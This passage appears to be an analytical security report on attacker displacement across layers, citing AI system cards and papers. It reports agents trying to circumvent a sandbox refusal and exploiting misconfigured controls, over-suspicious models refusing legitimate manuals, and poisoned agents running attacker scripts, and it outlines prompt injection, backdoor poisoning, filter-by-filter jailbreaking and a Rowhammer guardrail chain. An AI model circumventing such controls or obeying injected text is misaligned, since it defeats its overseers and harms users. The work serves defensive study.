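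The experiment has important limits. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does relatively little harm. The researchers controlled the training data, whereas an outsider would have to get 250 documents past a developer's filters without knowing which pages the developer will collect. Commercial models can also be much larger than 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents learned a more dangerous behaviour, running an attacker's script, but from far more planted text. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much of the extra text was needed. Both are laboratory demonstrations, the weakest grade of evidence for migration.

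Several organisations control parts of this layer. Website owners publish the text, contractors supply specialised data, and the developer decides what to include. The LiteLLM compromise affected one such contractor, Mercor. An intruder who can copy a contractor's data may be able to alter it too. A developer can check where documents came from, discard suspicious ones and test the trained model for odd behaviour, but a test will miss a backdoor if nobody tries the trigger. Removing a backdoor is harder than blocking a bad web page, because the developer has to change the model itself.

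### What the system cards report

Laboratories publish their test results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates direct attacks from indirect ones, so readers can compare attacks typed into the text box with attacks placed in documents. It also reports tests with Gray Swan, a company that collects attacks on AI systems. These tests measure the chance that at least one of 15 tries succeeds when the agent is writing code, using tools or operating a computer. The table adds OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which ChatGPT then offered to paying users, and GPT-6 Luna, which it offered to free users.

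| Model | Direct attacks that succeed | Indirect attacks that succeed | Gray Swan, within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% | – |

Every model was easier to attack through documents than through the text box. The gap was especially wide for GPT-6 Sol, which nearly always resisted direct attacks but followed about one indirect attack in 35. At that rate, if an attacker targeted 1,000 such agents, about 29 would follow the instructions. These results come from OpenAI's test environments, as TechRepublic notes, and do not measure the chance of a real breach. Most documents contain no attack, and most attackers are probably less skilled than the models OpenAI uses for testing.

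A newer model is not always safer. GPT-6 Luna let through 4.20% of indirect attacks, compared with 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, though OpenAI may have made the test harder in between. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November OpenAI adjusted how readily GPT-6.2 refuses high-risk requests, after finding that the model had become less resistant to users' attempts to get round its safety training.

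Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 are better still. The Decoder reported that the model resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and that Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 tries, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the browser scenarios were a fair sample of independent attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. We also can't conclude from the Gray Swan figure that Opus 5 is four times as safe as GPT-6 Astra, because the two companies may have used different selections of attacks.

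An agent's environment can affect its security more than its model does. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th the rate had reached 78.6%. Anthropic's safeguards lowered that to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 95% of attacks would have succeeded within 15 tries, so some situations must have been much harder to exploit than others. Newer models do far better, but even when the average success rate is low, an attack may nearly always work in a few situations.

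### Teaching the model to resist

The main defence inside the model is training. OpenAI trains GPT-Red through self-play, in which it attacks other models. It earns a reward for attacks that work, the other models learn to resist them while still completing their tasks, and both improve. The Decoder reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then uses GPT-Red's attacks to train the models it sells.

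This training clearly works, but it may work best against attacks like GPT-Red's, because a model will probably resist the attacker it trained against better than it resists others. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate of indirect attacks fell by a factor of 18 in OpenAI's GPT-Red tests. In Gray Swan's test, which uses attacks from outside the company, it fell by a factor of about three. The two tests measure slightly different things, but converting Gray Swan's figures to a rate per attempt still gives a factor of only about 3.5.

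Results also depend heavily on how hard the tester tries. OpenAI built a simulated message board with posts encouraging agents to disclose private information or approve improper access, and kept revising it to bring out bad behaviour. Fewer than 4% of attacks in the GPT-Red test succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but it followed the board's instructions 52% of the time. GPT-6 Astra read or used the board in 27% of runs but never followed its instructions.

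Developers can also add filters that check documents or the agent's behaviour for signs of an attack. A filter can send a suspicious task to another model, whose security then matters too. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blogger's reading of the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests was on the fallback model that takes over when the safeguards intervene. If that reading is right, a safeguard against one kind of misuse sent some tasks to a model that was easier to attack.

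A model can also learn to be too suspicious. According to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, OpenAI found that its models sometimes mistook ordinary obstacles in its tests for prompt injections. A deployed agent that makes this mistake might ignore a genuine warning or refuse to use a manual its user asked it to follow.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Because an attacker will sometimes fool the model, the other kind of defence restricts what the agent can do afterwards. For example, software outside the model could let an agent read a stranger's email but prevent it from sending anything to a new address until a person approves, so the attack could fail even if the model follows the attacker's instruction.

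This protects against every source at once, because it acts on the action, whatever text led to it. When the chances are small, the expected loss is roughly

(sum of the chances of a successful attack through each route) × (chance that the agent can carry it out) × damage

Suppose attackers can reach an agent by five routes, each with a 2% chance of a successful attack in a year, and each success costs the agent's owner 1,000. The expected annual loss is about 100. Training that makes the agent immune to malicious web pages removes one route and lowers the loss to 80, or by less if attackers switch to email. A limit that instead blocks three-quarters of harmful actions lowers the loss from 100 to 25, and an attacker gains nothing by moving from web pages to email, memory or skills.

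However, different attacks require different limits on an agent's actions. A restriction that begins only after the agent reads untrusted text would not stop a poisoned model, because the attacker's instruction is in the model's parameters and the agent may have read nothing suspicious. A permanent block on unknown servers would have stopped Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents from fetching the attacker's script. The vending machine needed two other limits, a sensible minimum price for each item and a rule that customers can cancel only their own orders. No limit on actions would help if the attacker only wanted the agent to give its user a wrong answer.

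By default, OpenAI's agents follow a policy that tells them when to pause and get the user's consent, for instance before a purchase. OpenAI reports that in simulated office work, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and its overall rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. GPT-6 Astra's overall rate was already lower without the policy, and fell only from 3.4% to 3.0% with it. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

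Those tests used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so they measure the agent's mistakes more than its resistance to an attacker. The policy is also just more text for the model to follow, so an injected instruction that can make the agent ignore its user could presumably make it skip the approval too.

A limit is more dependable when the agent cannot waive it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. Before it can run certain commands outside the sandbox, a second model checks them and can block them. In OpenAI's tests of what agents did after such a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, and in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the control. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts. No outsider was prompting the agents to do this, so the configuration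 would matter even more during an attack. A well-written request might also persuade a second model, but it would not override a fixed $20 spending limit.

### The price of a safer agent

An email agent is useful because it can read a stranger's message and reply without its user's help, so it saves much less time if it has to ask before every reply. If it drafts 40 replies a day and its user takes 30 seconds to check each one, the checks take 20 minutes. That may be acceptable for an office worker, but similar checks would defeat the purpose of a service that answers thousands of customers. Approval also becomes less reliable with use. If only one request in 10,000 is malicious, the user will have approved many harmless ones before it arrives and will probably have stopped reading them closely.

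OpenAI's results measure how far the approval policy reduced harm, but not how often it interrupted people or how many tasks went unfinished. paddo does report a performance loss from a related safeguard in Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. According to paddo, Fable's protections against hacking lowered its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points, and the loss came from tasks unrelated to hacking.

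Some agents can do their jobs with limited access. An agent that summarises web pages doesn't need to send money, and one that sorts invoices doesn't need to browse the web. A general assistant is harder to limit because it is useful mainly for combining private information, outside documents and the ability to act. An owner could divide the work between two agents, one that reads strangers' text and one that handles private files, but the second would have to treat the first one's reports as untrusted too.

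### Did hardened prompts push attackers towards documents?

The timing suggests that indirect injection did not begin as a response to a hardened text box. Researchers were demonstrating it by 2023, and EchoLeak followed in 2025, when the text box was still fairly weak. The Hacker News describes a direct attack that imitates a model's own reasoning and succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. It now succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red discovered this attack, so criminals may not have known about it, but its success rate on GPT-5.1 shows that developers had not yet closed the direct route.

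Successful attacks had become more valuable. A chatbot without tools can only produce text, while an agent may have access to a mailbox, a company's files or a payment card. Suppose a direct attack on a chatbot succeeds half the time and is worth 2 to the attacker, while an indirect attack on an agent succeeds 4% of the time and is worth 100. Ignoring the effort and money each attack takes, the expected gain is 1 from the chatbot and 4 from the agent. The attacker prefers the agent even though attacks on it succeed far less often, and would do so even if nobody had hardened the chatbot.

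The two routes also tend to suit different attackers. Someone who wants a model to explain how to make a weapon gains little by hiding the request in a stranger's email. Someone who wants that stranger's files cannot get them by typing into their own chat window. Hardening the chat window would not make the first attacker start going after strangers' files. It could cause migration when both routes serve the same goal. For example, a dishonest customer who wants a discount from a shop's AI agent could ask for it directly or hide an instruction in a product review that the agent will read. If the shop's records showed customers failing with the first method and then trying the second, that would be good evidence of migration.

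Attackers now have more reason to switch from the text box to documents, if they can use both, than they did in 2025. Against GPT-6 Sol, they would succeed about once in 10,000 tries through the text box and nearly 300 times as often through a document.

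## Filters on hosted models, open-weight models and the machine beneath

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on servers they control, and customers use them over the internet. A company that hosts a model this way can put filters around it. Typically, a smaller model checks each request before it reaches the main model, and another checks the answer before it reaches the user. The company also trains the main model to refuse harmful requests. Someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent has to get past both filters and the main model's training.

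A company that filters its hosted model is hardening the model layer against its own customers. A customer blocked by the filters can look for a way through them, switch to a model that has none, or attack the software and hardware that the filters run on.

### Getting past the filters one at a time

In theory, a stack of filters is very strong if the filters fail independently, unlike LiteLLM's approval rules, which one token could switch off. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the attacker plans the attack around the filters. Most of them work at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, or at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

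Researchers put one filter on the input to a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba and another on its output. They tested for catastrophic misuse with ClearHarm, a set of requests that have no plausible innocent purpose. Conventional attacks, such as rewording a request to make it more persuasive, succeeded 0% of the time. An attack aimed at each safeguard in turn succeeded 71% of the time.

The difference comes from what the attacker learns by failing. If a lock has three dials of 100 positions each, a thief may have to try a million combinations to open it, but 300 tries are enough if each dial clicks at the right position. A service that shows users which filter refused them gives attackers the same kind of feedback, so its filters are weaker together than their separate scores suggest.

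Hiding that information helps but doesn't solve the problem. The researchers also developed an attack against a different set of filters, which they controlled, and it succeeded 33% of the time when they used it on the original system. That figure may slightly overstate an attacker's chances, because the researchers saved time by checking their candidates against the target's filters separately, which an outsider might be unable to do.

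The filters in the test refused 15% of harmless requests, a strictness that helped the defender but that few paying customers would tolerate. The attacker benefited because the filters were small and the second one checked only finished answers, whereas a commercial service may check an answer as the model writes it. McKenzie and colleagues say their transferred attack would fail against that kind of filter. They did find weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking the components separately, so the approach can also be used against commercial systems.

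The filters still raised the switching cost, in the terms of the earlier worked example. They stopped every conventional attack on ClearHarm. The 71% attack took researchers 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor to develop, and most people who misuse a chatbot don't have that expertise or computing time.

When McKenzie and colleagues ran their tests, Claude Opus 4's API disclosed which component had blocked a request, and a user could infer the same about GPT-5 from how the service behaved. They recommend making all refusals look alike, running every filter even after one has flagged a request so that the response time doesn't reveal which one it was, and not releasing the filters or closely related ones to the public. Attackers would then know that the filters exist, as with the hidden car trackers, but not which one had caught them. Honest customers whose requests were refused by mistake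 would also find it harder to learn why.

Developers have since changed their safeguards, mostly in other ways. In January 2026, Anthropic described new filters that read the answer together with the request, which helps when an answer looks harmless by itself. McKenzie and colleagues had avoided that design in their own system because it exposes both filters to the user's wording, so a trick that gets past one may also get past the other. Since June, Anthropic's Fable models have passed some risky requests to a weaker model. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration makes repeated attempts harder, since a banned organisation needs a new identity as well as a new account. But none of these measures by itself prevents a user from finding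 out which safeguard was triggered.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it. Its developer can filter requests on its own website but can't control a copy on someone else's computer. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on copies already in circulation or withdraw the model. The model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but anyone who has the weights can often train them away.

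Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 shows how little a cautious developer can do to safeguard an open-weight model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model specifically to find security flaws, and that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. The reporters Baptista and Chen describe those controls as a system that screens risky requests, another that monitors the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The training comes with the downloaded model, but anyone running their own copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

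Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but others have reported similar results for Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, was less critical, describing the model's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed" in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

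Moonshot tried a control that still works after a model is downloaded. It says it removed hacking data from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Users can't switch off a gap in what a model has learned, though further training might fill it. AISI still found the model as good at simulated network attacks as Claude Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June. It might have done even better with the missing data.

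### How long a hosted model's filters matter

A filter on a hosted model can keep an ability from misusers only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally able model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long this takes, using an index that combines many tests of general ability. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score and the day the open model's weights came out.

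Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Other well-known releases fell in between, with Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days, Kimi K3 at 95 and DeepSeek-R1 at 130. Raschka also gives 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was its lag on 3 December, after another 29 days without a better open-weight release. The 64-day figure is a better measure of how long a filter mattered, because people could download an equivalent model once the weights were out.

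A general index can mislead about a particular dangerous skill. Computer attacks are the best-studied case. In July, AISI measured separate hacking skills on 70 short tasks and also ran the models on "ranges", simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of hacking ability compiled by Epoch AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then repeated the comparison on new ranges.

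| Source and month | What it tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October | Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | New simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed. It didn't clearly narrow during the second half of 2026, but the level of skill rose. The closed models of spring 2026 had made some of the largest jumps that AISI had seen, and by November anyone could download a model that had caught up with them. AISI's July ranges had no defenders and no penalties for triggering an alarm, so they show what a model could do to a poorly guarded network.

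The measured lag also depends on the test used. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. An attacker's real target is more like a secret test, so the true head start may be longer than the gap on public tests. It may also be longer because the leading companies often have an ability in their private models for some time before they sell it.

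Some commentators think open-weight models make filters on hosted models pointless, but this probably overstates the case, because filters can prevent misuse until an equally able open-weight model arrives. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that freely available models had closed the gap, so restricting a hosted model no longer keeps its abilities from malicious users. Suppose, though, that malicious users would succeed ten times a month with an unfiltered hosted model, the filters stop nine of the ten, and an equally able open-weight model arrives after five months. The filters would prevent 45 successful misuses in that time.

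| What blocked users do once the open model arrives | Successful misuses in a year |
|---|---|
| No filters, so nobody is blocked | 120 |
| All switch to the open model | 75 |
| Half switch | 43.5 |
| None switch | 12 |

Even if every blocked user switches, the filters prevent 45 misuses, all in the first five months. They prevent many more only if enough of those users don't switch.

### Do misusers switch?

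In the clearest documented switch from a filtered model to an open-weight one, the user was a defender. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, was fighting off an intruder. A commercial model refused to help, so the company used GLM-5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Defending a network often involves the same questions as attacking one, so a filter can't easily distinguish defenders from attackers. The episode shows that a refusal can lead a user to switch models. But Hugging Face could switch unusually easily, because handling open-weight models is its business.

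Neither price nor refusals would hold back a misuser. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on AISI's range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weakest of the three. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. A misuser would still need either the skill to set up a large model or a hosting company that won't ask what it is for, and would have to accept a model a few months behind the leading ones.

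There is also evidence that some misusers stay with hosted models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations after telling it that the work was legitimate security testing. Within hours of the second LiteLLM compromise, the attacker was testing which hosted models the stolen credentials could reach, though that attacker may have wanted free computing more than any particular model capability. Such cases are bound to dominate the public record, because providers can see misuse on their own services, while nobody can see what people do with a model they download and run on their own hardware.

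Many criminals may have no reason to seek out a more capable model of either kind. In the newsletter post *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, security practitioner Sanabria (2026) points out that attackers use AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of an attack. As of September, Sanabria had not seen them routinely using it to discover new flaws, and thought years-old flaws were still keeping them "well fed". This matches Allodi and colleagues' finding of work-averse attackers in the Symantec data.

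If large numbers of misusers had switched to GLM-5.3, damage might have risen after its weights came out. More than a month after the release, Lambert wrote that little had visibly changed, and that even an open-weight Claude Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. Then October brought a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in popular software, and more reported hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier view but admits to being nervous about it. The disclosures don't settle the matter, because defenders were using the same kinds of model to search for flaws. To show that misusers had switched, investigators would have to trace particular attacks to a downloaded model and find that the attackers had first tried a filtered one.

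A laboratory test shows what someone could do after switching to an open-weight model for misuse. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet delivered to users. The model used them to work out attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. With about $1,000 of computing, it produced a web page that could read files on any visitor's computer. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

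That result makes the months before an open-weight model catches up more valuable to defenders, but only if they use the time to get fixes installed as well as to find flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview while access was restricted. An attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 in September can't exploit a flaw on systems where the fix was installed in May. But a flaw whose fix is public and not yet installed may be easier to exploit than one that nobody has found.

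### Attacking the software and hardware under a filter

A filter is also a program, so it needs working software and reliable memory. In *Cascade*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) argue that stronger defences at the application level have made it harder to attack a model with words alone, so attackers increasingly combine flaws from several layers. They collected 100 research papers on attacks against models, 100 published software vulnerabilities and a set of known hardware attacks. They designed a system in which a language model searches this collection for combinations that suit a given target.

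Their main example is a chain of three steps. The target has a component that rewrites each incoming request, which tends to spoil the exact wording that many attacks rely on. It also has a guardrail, a filter model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. In the researchers' tests, a guardrail of this kind caught 63% of the harmful requests that the main model had failed to refuse.

The attack combines three steps, none of which would have been enough alone. The attacker first crashes the rewriting component through an ordinary software flaw, and the system keeps running without it because the component is optional. Next, the attacker uses Rowhammer, the memory attack that the Toronto researchers used on a graphics processor, to corrupt the guardrail's copy of the request. The guardrail then misclassifies the request, while the main model receives an intact copy. Finally, carefully chosen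 wording gets the main model to comply.

Banerjee and colleagues put the chain's success rate at between 57% and 77%, depending on which bit the attacker flips and how. They did not measure this by running the whole attack many times. They multiplied three rates, for example:

0.973 × 0.94 × 0.82 ≈ 0.75

The paper's estimate multiplies three probabilities, which is correct only if they are independent. The first is the chance of flipping the necessary bit, taken from an earlier paper on different equipment. The second is how often the most effective change tested on the guardrail's memory made it pass a harmful request. The third is how often the attack's wording worked on the main model, a small model with a billion parameters, in a test with about 50 requests.

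The calculation also assumes that the first step always works and that the attacker's program is already running on the same physical machine as the guardrail. If the attacker has a 50% chance of finding a usable flaw in the rewriting component and a 10% chance of landing on the right machine, the overall chance of success falls from 75% to just under 4% per attempt. The attacker could try again, but repeated attempts would give a defender more chances to notice that the component keeps crashing.

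The claim that application defences push attackers into such combinations is a prediction. The paper shows that the combinations are possible and gives plausible reasons for wanting them, but it doesn't document any attackers who switched to them. When the goal is an unsafe answer, as in the example, the expected-gain formula favours a different route. Someone blocked by the filters could download an open-weight model that answers almost anything, which takes far less skill than flipping bits in someone else's memory chip.

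A chain makes more sense when the attacker wants something that only the target has. In another combination from the paper, which fits this case better, the attacker tampers with the database that an AI agent consults, and the agent then sends users' private data to a malicious application. A downloaded model can't supply another company's customer records, so an attacker who wants them and finds the text box well defended has a reason to attack a lower layer.

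The layers in the main example would often have different owners. A company that sells a chatbot chooses the guardrail, volunteers may maintain the code in the rewriting component, and a cloud provider owns the memory. The company would see a brief crash in an optional component and a request that its guardrail approved, and might never connect the two. Some repairs are fairly easy. The company could make the system refuse requests whenever the rewriting component is down, though this would mean more interruptions for its customers. The cloud provider could turn on error-correcting memory, which makes single flipped bits much harder to exploit.

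Criminals have attacked the software under AI systems, as the LiteLLM compromises show. Rowhammer, a hardware attack that academic researchers have studied since 2014, is still mainly a laboratory technique. It has no well-documented criminal use against an AI service, and attackers who can find a leaked key have had little need for it.

### Confidential computing

Chip makers offer a defence called confidential computing for customers who don't want to trust the machine they rent. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but a program has to decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever controls the computer's operating system can then read it. With confidential computing, the processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts whatever it writes from there to memory, so the cloud provider's software can read only scrambled data. The processor also produces an attestation,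 a signed statement of which program is running inside, which the customer can check before sending anything secret.

A model developer could use confidential computing to run its model in another company's data centre without letting that company's administrators copy the weights. A hospital could send patient records to a hosted model with similar protection. Intel and AMD build the feature into their server processors, and Nvidia builds it into its recent AI chips. Customers then depend less on the cloud provider and more on the chip maker, which controls the keys behind the attestation.

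The protection is mainly against software. It doesn't stop a cleverly worded request, which the model processes the same way inside the protected area as outside it. Banerjee and colleagues add that the current versions from Intel, AMD and Nvidia lack integrity protection, so they don't prevent hardware from tampering with data. That claim is too broad for Intel's version, which can detect many changes by storing a short check value alongside the data. Encryption also makes precise tampering harder, since one flipped bit usually scrambles a whole block. But keeping data secret and keeping it unaltered are separate guarantees, so a customer who needs both has to check for both.

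In 2025, several academic teams published physical attacks on confidential computing. Two of them, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, used a small device placed between the processor and its memory. The device cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for TEE.fail. Both attacks worked because these processors, to save time, always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. With TEE.fail, the researchers extracted keys that sign attestations, so they could make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one. They showed that this also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips.

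These were laboratory demonstrations on machines the researchers owned, and nobody has publicly linked them to a theft. Intel and AMD regard such attacks as outside what the feature is meant to stop. That limit is reasonable for most customers, because a thief on another continent can't attach a device to a memory slot. A state that wants one company's weights might consider such an attack, but it would need somebody who could open the server without arousing suspicion, such as a technician at the data centre or an employee of the firm that delivers the machines.

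## Login security, help desks, stolen tokens and insiders

Most intruders can log in with somebody else's password, so they don't need to break into a server. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) blocks intruders who have only the password by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the user's phone. Companies have adopted MFA at different times over more than a decade, so no single date separates the periods before and after this hardening.

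### What a second factor stops

A code on a phone stops a criminal who has bought a list of old passwords, but not one who sets up a fake login page, asks the victim for the code and types it into the real site a few seconds later. A physical security key stops both. The site sends the key a random number to sign, and the browser adds the address of the page the user is on. If that page is a fake, the signature covers the wrong address and the real site rejects it.

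Researchers at Google and two American universities found in 2019 that codes sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks, while nobody who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing during the study. Google had said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it made keys compulsory. This is good evidence that keys stop phishing, but an attacker can also bypass the login page.

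### Ways around the login page

Employees lose their phones and security keys, so a company needs someone who can reset their login access. One criminal group phones help desks, poses as an employee and asks for a new password or a change to the MFA settings. The group has been active since at least early 2022 and overlaps with the Scattered Spider gang, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response business. Suppose one call in 20 succeeds. If the calls are independent and the help desk doesn't notice a pattern, the group has a 64% chance of getting in within 20 calls, however good the security keys are.

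A thief can also take over a session after the user has logged in. Once a website has checked both proofs, it gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with every request so the user doesn't have to log in again for each page. Malware called an infostealer can copy the cookie from the user's computer. The website then treats the thief as the user until the session ends.

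Programs also need credentials, but nobody is there to tap a security key when a program runs at night. Instead, a user approves the connection once, and the program receives an access token that it presents from then on. In the first half of 2025, a second group phoned employees and persuaded them to approve an attacker-controlled version of a legitimate application. An attacker can gain access this way even when MFA works as intended, because the real employee logs in and approves the connection.

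MFA can confirm that the person logging in is the one the company gave the account to, but not that the company should have trusted that person. An employee who steals already has a password and a second factor. Most of the malicious insiders in Mandiant's 2025 cases were North Korean IT workers who got hired under false identities. Mandiant also found criminals bribing employees and contractors for their credentials.

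### What the break-in statistics show

Mandiant records how intruders first got in. The table combines its 2026 figures with earlier ones from Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerability Exploitation and Credential Theft Now Top Initial Access Vectors* and figures for cloud services from SecurityWeek. Years refer to when the investigations took place, and a dash means these sources give no comparable figure.

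| How intruders got in | All, 2023 | All, 2024 | All, 2025 | Cloud, 2024 | Cloud, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 38% | 33% | 32% | – | 6% |
| Stolen credential | 10% | 16% | 9% | 35% | 16% |
| Email phishing | 17% | 14% | 6% | 39% | 15% |
| Telephone deception | – | – | 11% | 6% | 23% |
| Another company's systems | – | – | 5% | – | 17% |
| Insider | – | 5% | 6% | – | 14% |

Email phishing stood at 22% in 2022. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting arm, says it fell because attackers turned to the telephone as automated email controls improved. The cloud figures fit that explanation well, but SecurityWeek attributes the rise in telephone deception there largely to two gangs, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider. Their activity could have raised the share even if no email phishers had switched to the telephone.

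Some attackers buy access from a specialist, so they can change method without learning a new technique and may need to do little more than find another supplier. In 2025, 9% of Mandiant's investigations involved this division of labour, up from 4% in 2022. The median time between the specialist's break-in and the buyer's arrival fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds.

An attack method's share of break-ins can also rise when no attacker switches to it. Suppose there are 100 break-ins a year, with 40 through phishing, 30 through software flaws and 30 by other means. Better email filters then stop 30 of the phishing break-ins, and those attackers give up. Software flaws still account for 30 break-ins, but the total has fallen to 70, so their share rises from 30% to 43%.

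A change of definition can have the same effect. Mandiant refined its phishing categories for 2025 to separate live conversations from emails that people open on their own, which may explain part of the drop from 14% to 6%. Verizon also changed a category in its Data Breach Investigations Report, which pools cases from many organisations. In the 2026 edition, software flaws rose from 20% to 31% of breaches and overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, but Security Point Break (2026) notes that Verizon had moved pretexting (deceiving someone with an invented story) into its own category, which accounts for some of the fall.

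The two series cover nearly the same period, since Verizon's 2026 edition runs from November 2024 to October 2025. If attackers everywhere had switched from passwords to software flaws, the share for flaws should have risen in both. Verizon's rose by 11 percentage points, while Mandiant's fell by one. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame the rise more on slow patching than on AI, and the average time to patch had grown by almost two weeks. If they are right, software became easier to attack, and the rise may have had nothing to do with stronger logins.

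Each series also depends on whose cases it counts. SecurityWeek points out that Mandiant's figures describe its clients, not attacks worldwide. Even among those clients, the figures vary widely by region and year. Software flaws accounted for 64% of cases in the Asia-Pacific region in 2024 but 33% in 2025, compared with 51% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that year. A few large campaigns can produce swings of that size.

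Mandiant's percentages also exclude cases in which investigators could not determine how the intruder got in, which made up 34% of its 2024 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Understanding 2024 cyber attack trends*. Stolen credentials accounted for 16% of the rest, or about 11% of all cases. They may also be common among the unexplained cases, because an intruder with a valid password leaves fewer traces than one who breaks something to get in. If stolen credentials explained all of those cases, they would account for about 45% of the total.

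Finally, the categories record only the first step of an attack. Zeabur (2026), a platform that hosts customers' software, reports that an attacker broke in through a flaw in a public-facing service in August 2026. The attacker found an old but powerful access key there and used it to read the settings of an internal system, which included the master key to Zeabur's Amazon cloud account. This breach would count as a software flaw, although every later step depended on stolen credentials. Mandiant's and Verizon's headline percentages also don't distinguish victims who used MFA from those who didn't, so they can't show how much of any shift MFA caused.

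### The Drift tokens

Salesforce, which stores customer records for other companies, began requiring its customers to use MFA in February 2022. The rule covered people logging in, but not programs that connect with a token. One such program was Drift, an AI chat agent that many companies put on their websites. Salesloft, the company behind Drift, held tokens that gave it access to its customers' Salesforce records.

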